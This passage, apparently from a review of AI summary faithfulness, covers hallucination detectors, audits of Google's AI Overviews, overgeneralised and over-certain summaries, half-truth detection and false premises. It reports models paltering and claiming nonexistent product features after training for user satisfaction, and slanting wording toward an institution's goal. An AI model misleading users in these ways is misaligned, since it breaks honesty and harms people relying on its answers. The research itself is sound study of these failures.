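The Out-Dependent class is also broad. It includes the summary's sentence about Nicklaus's Masters victories, which interprets the source, and the stroke sentence in the Tensol example, which only adds to it. E entails both sentences without the source, since an encyclopedia, for example, lists Nicklaus's victories. The Fabricated label likewise covers both false additions and additions that nobody can verify.

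### What VeriGray found

VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from an existing collection, discarded the old labels and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students annotated the sentences, searching the web where the source was not enough. Five language models then judged most of the sentences, and the annotators rechecked any sentence on which a model disagreed with them.

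The annotators labelled 74% of the sentences faithful (61% explicitly supported and 13% implicitly) and about 15% unfaithful, including 12% that were fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The unfaithful share was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences, at 16%. GPT-5 thus added material from outside its sources fairly often, but outside evidence supported most of it.

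Ding and colleagues also used the same data to test detectors. For the table below, they left out the Out-Dependent, ambiguous and No-Fact sentences, so each detector only had to separate clearly faithful sentences from clearly unfaithful ones. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences found | Flags that were correct |
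|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted language models** | | | |
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 73.1 | 48.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.5 | 39.0 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4 | 21.3 | 90.1 |
| **Models trained as checkers** | | | |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Lynx 8B | 61.7 | 37.0 | 34.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
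| ANAH-v2 | 53.3 | 11.7 | 31.0 |
| **Word probabilities** | | | |
| CCP | 58.9 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| **Model internals** | | | |
| ReDeEP | 57.1 | 66.7 | 20.1 |
| LLM-Check (hidden states) | 54.7 | 56.0 | 19.2 |
| LLM-Check (attention) | 53.6 | 59.3 | 18.3 |
| **Retrieval of evidence, then an entailment test** | | | |
| InFusE | 46.8 | 38.0 | 14.4 |

Prompted language models did best, but even GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. ReDeEP found two thirds of them, but only 20% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Flagging sentences at random would have given about 17%, the share of unfaithful sentences in the test.

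The top score is probably somewhat inflated. GPT-5 was given web pages the annotators had collected, while a checker in ordinary use would have to find its own. GPT-5 was also one of the five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to reconsider their labels.

Out-Dependent sentences were harder. When the prompted models had to choose among all the classes, they identified few of these sentences and labelled most of them faithful. Access to the web pages made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more reliable, but it did not find more of these sentences. GPT-5 with web pages worked better when it accepted only sentences it classed as explicitly supported. It accepted over 60% of all sentences this way, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

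### Google's AI Overviews

VeriGray's models date from 2025 or earlier, and its annotators worked with a few hundred summaries. Xu and colleagues examined a newer and far more widely read product, Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results with links to pages that are supposed to support them. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

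The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. One overview, for example, listed AXS as a place to buy Coachella tickets, though none of its cited pages mentioned the site. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flight around the Moon that never entered orbit. Still, 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims.

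Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 11% may still be too high. The software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when the overview was written and when the researchers visited the cited page.

In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with checkable citations, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. They also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, although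 none of the cited pages recommended it.

The gap between the audits is surprising because health was the best-supported subject in the earlier one, at 95%. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues also used long, realistic medical questions and a stricter checker, and they corrected for the checker's known errors. They compared each statement with the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. A true statement with the wrong link could therefore fail Agnoli's audit but pass Xu's.

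Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's medical accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The model that wrote the overviews may have answered largely from stored knowledge, or written the answer first and then looked for matching pages. The researchers could not tell which, and some of the sources may also have been out of date.

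Models with better stored knowledge might add material from outside the source more often. The startup Oumi used one language model to judge whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and its own model to judge whether the linked pages supported them. The Decoder reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. A Google spokesperson said the study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*.

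### Whether a true addition is an error

Under a strict reading of faithfulness, such as the one in *Averaging Bias*, anything added to the source is unfaithful, even if it is true. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* gives a practical reason for this strictness. If a student asks what they need to study in a certain country, and the reference material lists documents A and B, an answer that adds a plausible document C could waste the student's time and money. Nothing in the answer would distinguish C from the two real requirements.

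Readers also use a summary to learn what a particular document says, such as a contract or a witness statement, and a true fact from elsewhere gives them a wrong impression of its contents. Citations make this worse. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly states a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. A reader who follows the link will find what looks like proof that the correct dose is wrong.

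The case for allowing true additions is that a summary should help its reader, and statements taken only from the source may not do that. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers of summaries on controversial topics valued expert judgment that "did not have a reference". They liked mentions of ongoing trials and warnings that it was too early for a firm conclusion. They also didn't want a summary to repeat errors from its source, and correcting an error means adding material. FaithBench, which supplied VeriGray's documents, has a "Benign" label for true additions that readers accept or welcome, and Qi and colleagues' FHSumBench also separates true additions from false ones.

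A reader who has only the source can't tell whether a model's additions are true, so it matters how often they are. Across all the models in VeriGray, 12% of sentences were fabricated and 9% were Out-Dependent, so fewer than half of the sentences that went beyond the source had outside support. For GPT-5 the proportion was roughly 70%, which strengthens the case for accepting additions but still leaves many that a reader should not trust. GPT-5's error rate is 6% if an evaluator accepts Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences, and about 22% if the evaluator rejects them.

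## Claims that are true only in a narrow sense

A summary can mislead just by leaving something out. Sentence C of the Tensol example, "Tensol lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg", is true only within an age limit that the sentence omits.

A half-truth, by contrast, is accurate as stated but leads readers to a false conclusion because it omits something relevant. "Four people on placebo reported dizziness" is true without any added condition, but it makes the placebo look like the problem because it leaves out the eleven people on Tensol who were dizzy. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, reserve the term for cases where the missing information would significantly change how plausible the claim's implied message is.

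Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead on purpose. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that praised an investment fund's strong past returns and left out its high risks. If Marlin put the sentence about the placebo in an advertisement to hide Tensol's side effect, that would also be paltering. Whether a model can do anything on purpose is disputed. Liang and colleagues attribute an "effective intent" to it, meaning the outcomes it prioritises.

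### Why readers fill the gap

Sentence C doesn't mention age, yet most readers would take it to apply to adults of any age. The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences of this kind. He proposed that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, and so is truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation requires. An implicature is a conclusion that a listener draws from this assumption and not from the words alone. A patient of 70 who read sentence C might reason as follows:

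1. This sentence is supposed to tell me what the trial found.
2. Whoever wrote it had the full account of the trial.
3. If the tablet worked only at some ages, that would matter to almost anyone considering it, and a few extra words would have covered it.
4. The sentence mentions no age limit.
5. The tablet therefore works at my age.

Each step is reasonable, but the third assumes that the summary was written with care, and it was not. To take these steps, the reader only has to believe that the text is a competent summary, not that a model cooperates as a person would.

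Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. "Tensol lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg, but only in people under 60" is consistent, so the wider conclusion is not part of C's literal meaning. Evaluators who go by the literal wording may therefore pass C, but those who consider what readers will conclude will fail it.

The grammar of C makes the wider reading easier because C is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many patients benefit or which ones. They warn that such sentences can prompt overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. They compared laypeople, scientists and language models, and suggest that models may overuse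 generics because the models rate them as more credible than they should.

### Over-general summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden scientific results. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles. The researchers classed a text as generalised if it presented at least one result in any of these ways:

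- as a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people who took part;
- as a recommendation, such as advice to prescribe a treatment.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Like sentence C, that claim omits the comparison and the trial's limits.

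The table gives the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that were generalised. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% were generalised. The right-hand column gives the results when the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
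| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this explanation. A more mundane possibility is that the request led to longer summaries. A single broad claim was enough for a summary to count as generalised, so longer summaries may have qualified more often simply because they contained more claims.

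The researchers compared the models with human writers using 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of being generalised that the experts' summaries had (odds ratio 4.85). If half of the experts' summaries had been generalised, that ratio would put the models' share at about 83%, so it doesn't mean that five times as many were generalised. The experts also set a high standard, because they were writing for other experts and had less reason to exaggerate than press offices do.

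These figures count broadened wording, which doesn't always mislead readers. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the change of tense. The error in the dulaglutide summary is much more serious, but the figures count both equally. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original texts as their baseline without checking whether the evidence justified a broader claim.

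### Certainty in newer models

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related problem, measuring how certain a statement sounds rather than how widely it applies. In their opening example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B dropped the word "possible" when it paraphrased the sentence, which could push a doctor towards treating a disease that the patient might not have.

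The researchers had models rewrite single scientific findings in the style of The New York Times and paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and judged whether one sounded more certain. Its judgments correlated more strongly with the consensus of human annotators (0.47) than the average annotator's did (0.34). The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the level of certainty, for the largest model tested from each company.

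| Task and model | Raised | Lowered | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Findings rewritten as news** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 69.5 |
| **Radiology sentences paraphrased** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.5 | 3.1 | 18.6 |

All three models often changed how certain findings sounded, but the direction varied. GPT-5.4 made news findings sound less certain roughly twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so newer models don't all exaggerate. Human journalists also changed the certainty in 23.9% of their published versions of these findings, according to the same judge, though they may have had other aims and more context.

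A smaller experiment with longer texts comes closer to ordinary summarisation. Models, including the small GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match with the original, and it rose between 3 and 11 times as often as it fell. The researchers have not yet validated this version of the judge against human ratings. Repeated paraphrasing can raise certainty in more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. Summarising a summary may carry the same risk.

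The two studies disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised summaries at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting, mostly towards greater certainty. They also found that the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9% when they told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. An instruction that names the property to preserve may work better than a general request for accuracy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

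A related error appears when models answer medical questions. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 noted that no randomised trials had tested an operation on the shoulder blade for people with muscular dystrophy, but still answered that the operation improved arm function. The correct answer was "no evidence".

### Why checking each sentence is not enough

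A checker that looks for changes in certainty can catch some of these errors. One of the questions for language-model judges in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* asks whether a summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests". Half-truths are harder to catch because there may be nothing wrong with any individual sentence. Someone could make this summary by copying two sentences from the Tensol article:

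> Marlin Pharma tested the tablet Tensol on 240 adults for 12 weeks. In people under 60, blood pressure fell 4 mmHg more on Tensol than on placebo.

Every claim is faithful, and the second sentence states the age limit. But the summary omits that the tablet did not work in older people and that almost three times as many people reported dizziness on it as on placebo. Extractive programs, which copied whole sentences, could produce such misleading summaries long before language models were in common use. They could also copy "In older people, it fell no more on Tensol than on placebo" without the sentence before it, so the reader would not know what "it" was.

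A test that only checks whether the source supports each claim can't penalise omissions. If a source entails a set of claims, it also entails any subset of them, so deleting a claim from a faithful summary leaves it faithful, provided the remaining sentences keep their meaning. Deleting a doubtful but important warning could even improve the score. To find a half-truth, a checker has to look at what the summary left out.

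### TRACER

Tang and colleagues built a program, TRACER, that does this for political claims. It takes a claim, a set of evidence sentences and the verdict of an existing fact-checking system, then decides whether the missing evidence should change the verdict. Applied to sentence C, with the rest of the Tensol article as evidence, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Align the evidence.** A trained classifier labels each evidence sentence as presented in the claim or hidden. The sentences about older people and dizziness are hidden.
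2. **Infer the intended conclusion.** A language model writes down the message that the claim is likely to convey, perhaps that Tensol helps people with high blood pressure.
3. **Test the hidden evidence.** A model lists assumptions on which the conclusion depends, such as "Tensol works in older people". It then supposes that each assumption is false and judges whether the conclusion becomes less likely. If so, the program searches the hidden sentences for any that support or contradict the assumption. The sentence about older people contradicts this one, which makes it critical hidden evidence.
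4. **Reassess the claim.** A model reconsiders the original verdict in light of the critical evidence and labels the claim true, half-true or false.

A fact-checking system accepted the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" because bills had gone up. TRACER inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies, found omitted evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

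Tang and colleagues tested the program on PolitiFact-Hidden, a collection of 14,994 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The site's ratings suit the purpose because a claim has to be both accurate and complete to earn "True", while "Mostly True" and "Half True" indicate missing context. The researchers merged these last two ratings into one half-true class and used 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025 as the test set.

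Adding TRACER to two existing methods raised their F1 scores for half-truths. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are half-truths) with recall (the share of half-truths found). With HiSS, which splits a claim into parts and checks each one, F1 rose from 44.4 to 60.5. With a method that asks a model to reason step by step, it rose from 52.8 to 60.2. Most of the gain with HiSS came from recall, which rose from 37.9% to 66.8%. HiSS with TRACER still missed a third of the half-truths, and about 45% of the claims it labeled half-true were not half-truths.

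The researchers also added the components to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the conclusion raised F1 for half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and listing assumptions raised it to 61.2. But the list also produced false alarms, and the average F1 across all three verdicts fell from 64.7 to 61.7. Testing which assumptions the conclusion depended on raised that average to 65.7 and lowered F1 for half-truths by less than a point. A checker therefore has to find missing information and also ignore omissions that make no difference.

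That second part could be harder for summaries, because a one-page summary of a 50-page report leaves out nearly all of it, and a TRACER-like checker would have to consider thousands of omitted sentences. The evidence is easier to obtain, though, since the source is already available, whereas checking a political claim requires a search. The published tests cover only political claims and use older GPT models.

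### Order and wording

A summary can contain every relevant fact and still leave a distorted impression. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) studied this with 160 invented decisions in areas such as finance, healthcare and law, each with three facts in favour and three against, all true within the scenario. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as a neutral aid to the decision and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan. Both prompts listed the same facts in the same order, and nobody asked the models to deceive.

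The models hardly ever dropped a fact. When they had a goal, the share of unfavourable facts they included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%. The order of the facts changed more. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often on average. Wording also shifted towards the goal in all twelve configurations. On a scale from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (in its favour), the wording score rose by 0.20 on average, and by almost exactly that amount for GPT-5.4.

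In the health plan example, the neutral summary listed a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 and no cover outside the plan's network except in listed emergencies. In the summary written for the insurer, the maximum became "just $8,900" and the exclusion became an "emergency safety net". The model also added a claim that the restriction kept premiums low. A faithfulness checker could catch this claim, since none of the six facts was about premiums, but it would probably accept "just $8,900" because the number is right.

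Two annotators compared the two summaries in each of the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading in 56% of their verdicts on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs. The automatic scores therefore reflect something people notice, though far from perfectly. Prompting the model not to soften or amplify any fact reduced the shift in wording by more than 60% in the two small models tested.

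JANUS probably underestimates omissions in ordinary summaries, because its models had only six short facts to cover and could easily include all of them. A model summarizing a long report in at most 200 words has to leave things out, and a goal could then influence what it omits.

News previews, the headline and picture that social media sites show for an article, are extremely compressed. In *What’s Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of misleading previews by simulating what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the full context. A preview could be factually correct and still lead to a judgment that the article did not support. The usual cause was a local gap, such as missing background, rather than a different framing of the whole story. Openly available models often failed to recognise these cases, but special training made a model with 8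 billion weights as accurate as one with 235 billion. Rewriting the headline did not always help, because in some previews the picture was misleading.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, uses the same comparison to define misleading messages in general. A message is misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. One example is a post with correct poverty figures for the Trump and Biden years. It encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, but says too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

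Yi applied the definition to 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. Among those with an identified cause, the most common causes were unsupported inference (24.8%), exaggeration (22.8%) and omission or selective presentation (17.6%), while fabrication accounted for 16.1%. These messages were suspicious enough to attract a fact-checker, so the shares can't be applied to AI summaries. Yi's detection results are more relevant. Five recent models, given only a message and its context, described its likely interpretation, and 84% to 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference. They were much worse at identifying how the message misled. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

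The test did not give the models the evidence that the fact-checkers had used. A checker for summaries would have the source and could use it to work out which interpretation was warranted. Yi's results suggest that current models can already predict what a reader will conclude, which is the other half of the comparison. But GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference interpretations before people checked them, which may have made them easier for models to match.

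### Training on human preferences

Models may learn to leave out awkward information because reinforcement learning from human feedback trains them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. A rater can easily see that an answer is clear and confident, but may not notice that a condition is missing. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as one reason for overgeneralisation.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped users choose among three products. Users could see only the prices and relied on the assistant for everything else. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of the answers received the top rating, and paltering rose by 57.8%, more than the three other kinds of misleading language in the study. When the assistant had no information about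 a feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that its answers depended less on the truth after training, but that the model was no more confused about what was true.

Paltering also did more damage after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value users got from their choices. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the loss from unverified claims stayed a little over 0.5. This may be because users find it harder to discount a true statement than an unsupported one.

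The size of these effects is specific to the shop. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9%. A language model did the labelling. Human judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, though the model matched their majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. Summarising also differs from the shop task because there is no product to recommend. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can encourage selective truth-telling, but not that this explains over-general summaries.

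Other evidence suggests that preference training isn't the whole explanation. Commercial chatbots generally receive some form of it, yet the Claude models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did not generalise significantly more than the original abstracts. GPT-5.4 often made news findings sound less certain. Imitation of a genre may also matter. Belem and colleagues noticed that Claude and Gemini adopted the phrasing of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered", when asked to write news. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between whether a model already treated a claim as true and whether it strengthened that claim.

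### Which omissions matter

Every summary omits something, so a rule against omission would forbid summaries. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch discusses Peters and Chin-Yee's study and argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A reader who wants to know roughly what a paper is about doesn't need the dose and duration of every treatment.

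TRACER and Yi's definition suggest a workable test. An omission matters if it meets two conditions:

1. A typical reader would draw some conclusion from the summary that affects how they use it.
2. The same reader would abandon, narrow or noticeably revise that conclusion after reading the omitted passage.

The test covers omissions that make a finding look weaker as well as those that make it look stronger. The test also depends on the reader. Williams defined faithfulness separately for each audience of the clinical trial summaries. For clinicians, the definition emphasized patient selection and side effects; for patients, the balance of risks and benefits; and for insurers, the main outcomes and comparisons. The table applies the test to sentence C.

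| Left out of sentence C | Does it matter? |
|---|---|
| Tensol did no better than placebo in older people | Yes, to older patients, their doctors and insurers |
| The 4 mmHg is the difference from placebo | Yes, to anyone comparing Tensol with another treatment |
| Eleven people on Tensol and 4 on placebo felt dizzy | Yes, to a patient deciding whether to take it |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Yes, to an insurer considering years of treatment, but less to someone who wants the main result |
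| The trial included 240 adults | Mainly to readers judging how reliable the result is |

By this standard, the change of tense in the coffee summary is harmless, while the missing limits in the dulaglutide summary are not. Evaluators will still disagree, because they have to guess what a typical reader would conclude. They can reduce the guesswork by asking actual readers what they conclude from the summary alone, and asking again after they read the omitted passage.

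Including an important condition often takes only a few words. "In people under 60, Tensol lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo" is only seven words longer than sentence C and corrects two of its omissions. But it would still be a half-truth for a 70-year-old reader, who might assume that nobody had tested the tablet on people their age. Marlin had tested it on that age group, and it had not worked.

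## False premises in the source or the request

A model can summarise carefully and still mislead readers if the source document or the user's request contains a falsehood. The Tensol article, for example, makes a false claim about headaches.

### Presupposition and the negation test

A presupposition is something that a writer takes for granted in a sentence instead of asserting it. The usual way to find one is to negate the sentence and check what it still implies. A reader of either "Marlin regrets stopping the Tensol trial" or its negation, "Marlin does not regret stopping the Tensol trial", would conclude that Marlin had stopped the trial, so the stop is a presupposition. By contrast, "Marlin stopped the Tensol trial" asserts the stop, so negating that sentence denies it.

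Requests have presuppositions too. Suppose the trial ran for its planned 12 weeks and a user types, "Summarise why Marlin stopped the trial." The request presupposes that Marlin stopped it, and so would "Don't summarise why Marlin stopped the trial." A model that followed the request might write that Marlin stopped the trial because eleven people on Tensol had reported dizziness. The user's assumption would then be a claim in the summary, and the real figure from the article would make it more believable.

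The last sentence of the Tensol article also contains a false premise: "Because high blood pressure causes headaches, patients will notice when the tablet works." Changing "will notice" to "won't notice" would leave the mistake about headaches in place. A reader can therefore dispute whether patients will notice without questioning the claim about headaches.

A false premise can reach a model in three ways, but comparing the summary with its source reliably exposes only one of them, a false premise in the request.

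| Origin of the error | Tensol example | Comparison with the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source contains a falsehood | High blood pressure causes headaches. | The summary passes |
| The source is retracted or out of date | The journal withdraws the trial report because Marlin invented the data. | The summary passes, unless the checker also has the retraction notice |
| The request takes a falsehood for granted | Summarise why Marlin stopped the trial. | The summary fails if it gives a reason, since the article mentions no stop |

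Most experiments on sources use falsehoods that the text asserts, which are easy to insert into a document. Experiments on requests use presupposed ones.

### False recommendations in hospital notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Some prompts used real hospital discharge notes, each with one fabricated recommendation inserted by two physicians. Others used 140 health myths that physicians had selected from public forums, or short clinical scenarios that physicians had written or checked. The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Ten other versions presented the same content with a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority.

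Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives the percentages in the table.

| Text containing the falsehood | Falsehoods accepted | Arguments that raised acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | Almost 47% | Appeal to authority, slippery slope |
| Physicians' scenarios | Few | Appeal to authority, and circular reasoning to a smaller extent |
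| Forum posts | 9% | None noticeably |
| All texts | About 32% | Appeal to authority, slippery slope |

Most of the fallacious arguments lowered acceptance or made little difference. An appeal to popularity had the largest effect, reducing overall acceptance to about one in eight, perhaps because "everyone says so" is typical of the rumours that models have learned to reject.

Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions only nine models and just over a million prompts. It describes one of the altered notes, which advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Other notes told patients to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to "activate" it. More than half of the models accepted at least some such recommendations.

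Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted over 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models with medical training did consistently worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

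Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's style influences these models more than its correctness does. The results only partly support this, because the texts differed in their falsehoods as well as their style. Many of the forum myths circulated widely, so the models had probably seen corrections of them in training, but the newly invented recommendations had no published corrections. The physicians' scenarios were also clinical texts, yet the models accepted few of the falsehoods in them.

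The study tested error detection, not summarising. A model asked only for a summary isn't told to look for mistakes, so it might repeat more of them. It might also shorten the text by leaving out the false recommendation.

### Trust in sources and agreement with users

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested the effect of authority by keeping the falsehood the same and changing only who endorsed it. They asked eight models trivia questions, first without a note and then with one saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. The researchers also varied the note's wording for five openly available models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and attributing the answer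 to a verified source changed the most.

In another version, the user claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. Most models adopted that answer less often when it came from the user than when it came from the source. The two influences are easy to confuse. For example, one authority prompt in Omar and colleagues' study, as Reuters quotes it, begins "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid", so the user is the authority even though the falsehood is in the document.

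Kumar and Chopra then tested whether the two kinds of deference have separate causes inside a model. Let h be the residual stream, the running list of numbers inside the model, at a given layer. The researchers averaged h over prompts with the false source note and subtracted the average over prompts without it. The difference is a direction, v, that captures the effect of the note. They computed another direction for the user's endorsement. Then they removed one direction at a time while the model was answering:

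h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here v has length 1, h · v measures how much of h lies along v, and α = 1 removes all of that part. The table shows how many percentage points this cut from Qwen3.5-27B's rate of agreement with the wrong answer. As a control, the researchers also removed a direction associated with the model's usual assistant personality.

| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
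|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Two other models, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, showed a similar separation. In OLMo 2, however, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. In models with this separation, training a model not to flatter its users could leave its deference to sources largely unchanged.

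Removing that trust could also make a model worse at summarising, since a faithful summary has to follow its source. Kumar and Chopra removed a related "authority" direction and found no loss of accuracy on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but they did not test summaries.

### Retracted and outdated sources

A journal retracts an article when it no longer considers the findings reliable, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The notice is often a separate document, so an old copy of the article doesn't mention the retraction. A model given that copy can identify the retraction only from its training data or by looking it up.

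A retracted article can still contain true statements. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted an article on a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet because of problems with how researchers had assigned participants to diets. It also published a new analysis of the trial, which reached broadly similar conclusions. A summary of the original article would misstate the strength of the evidence more than the effects of the diet.

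Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted the articles or other researchers had seriously questioned them. The team asked ChatGPT to assess each article's quality 30 times, which produced 6,510 reports. None mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. ChatGPT gave 190 of the articles relatively high scores. It criticised the lowest-scoring ones for academic weaknesses and described the topics of five as "controversial".

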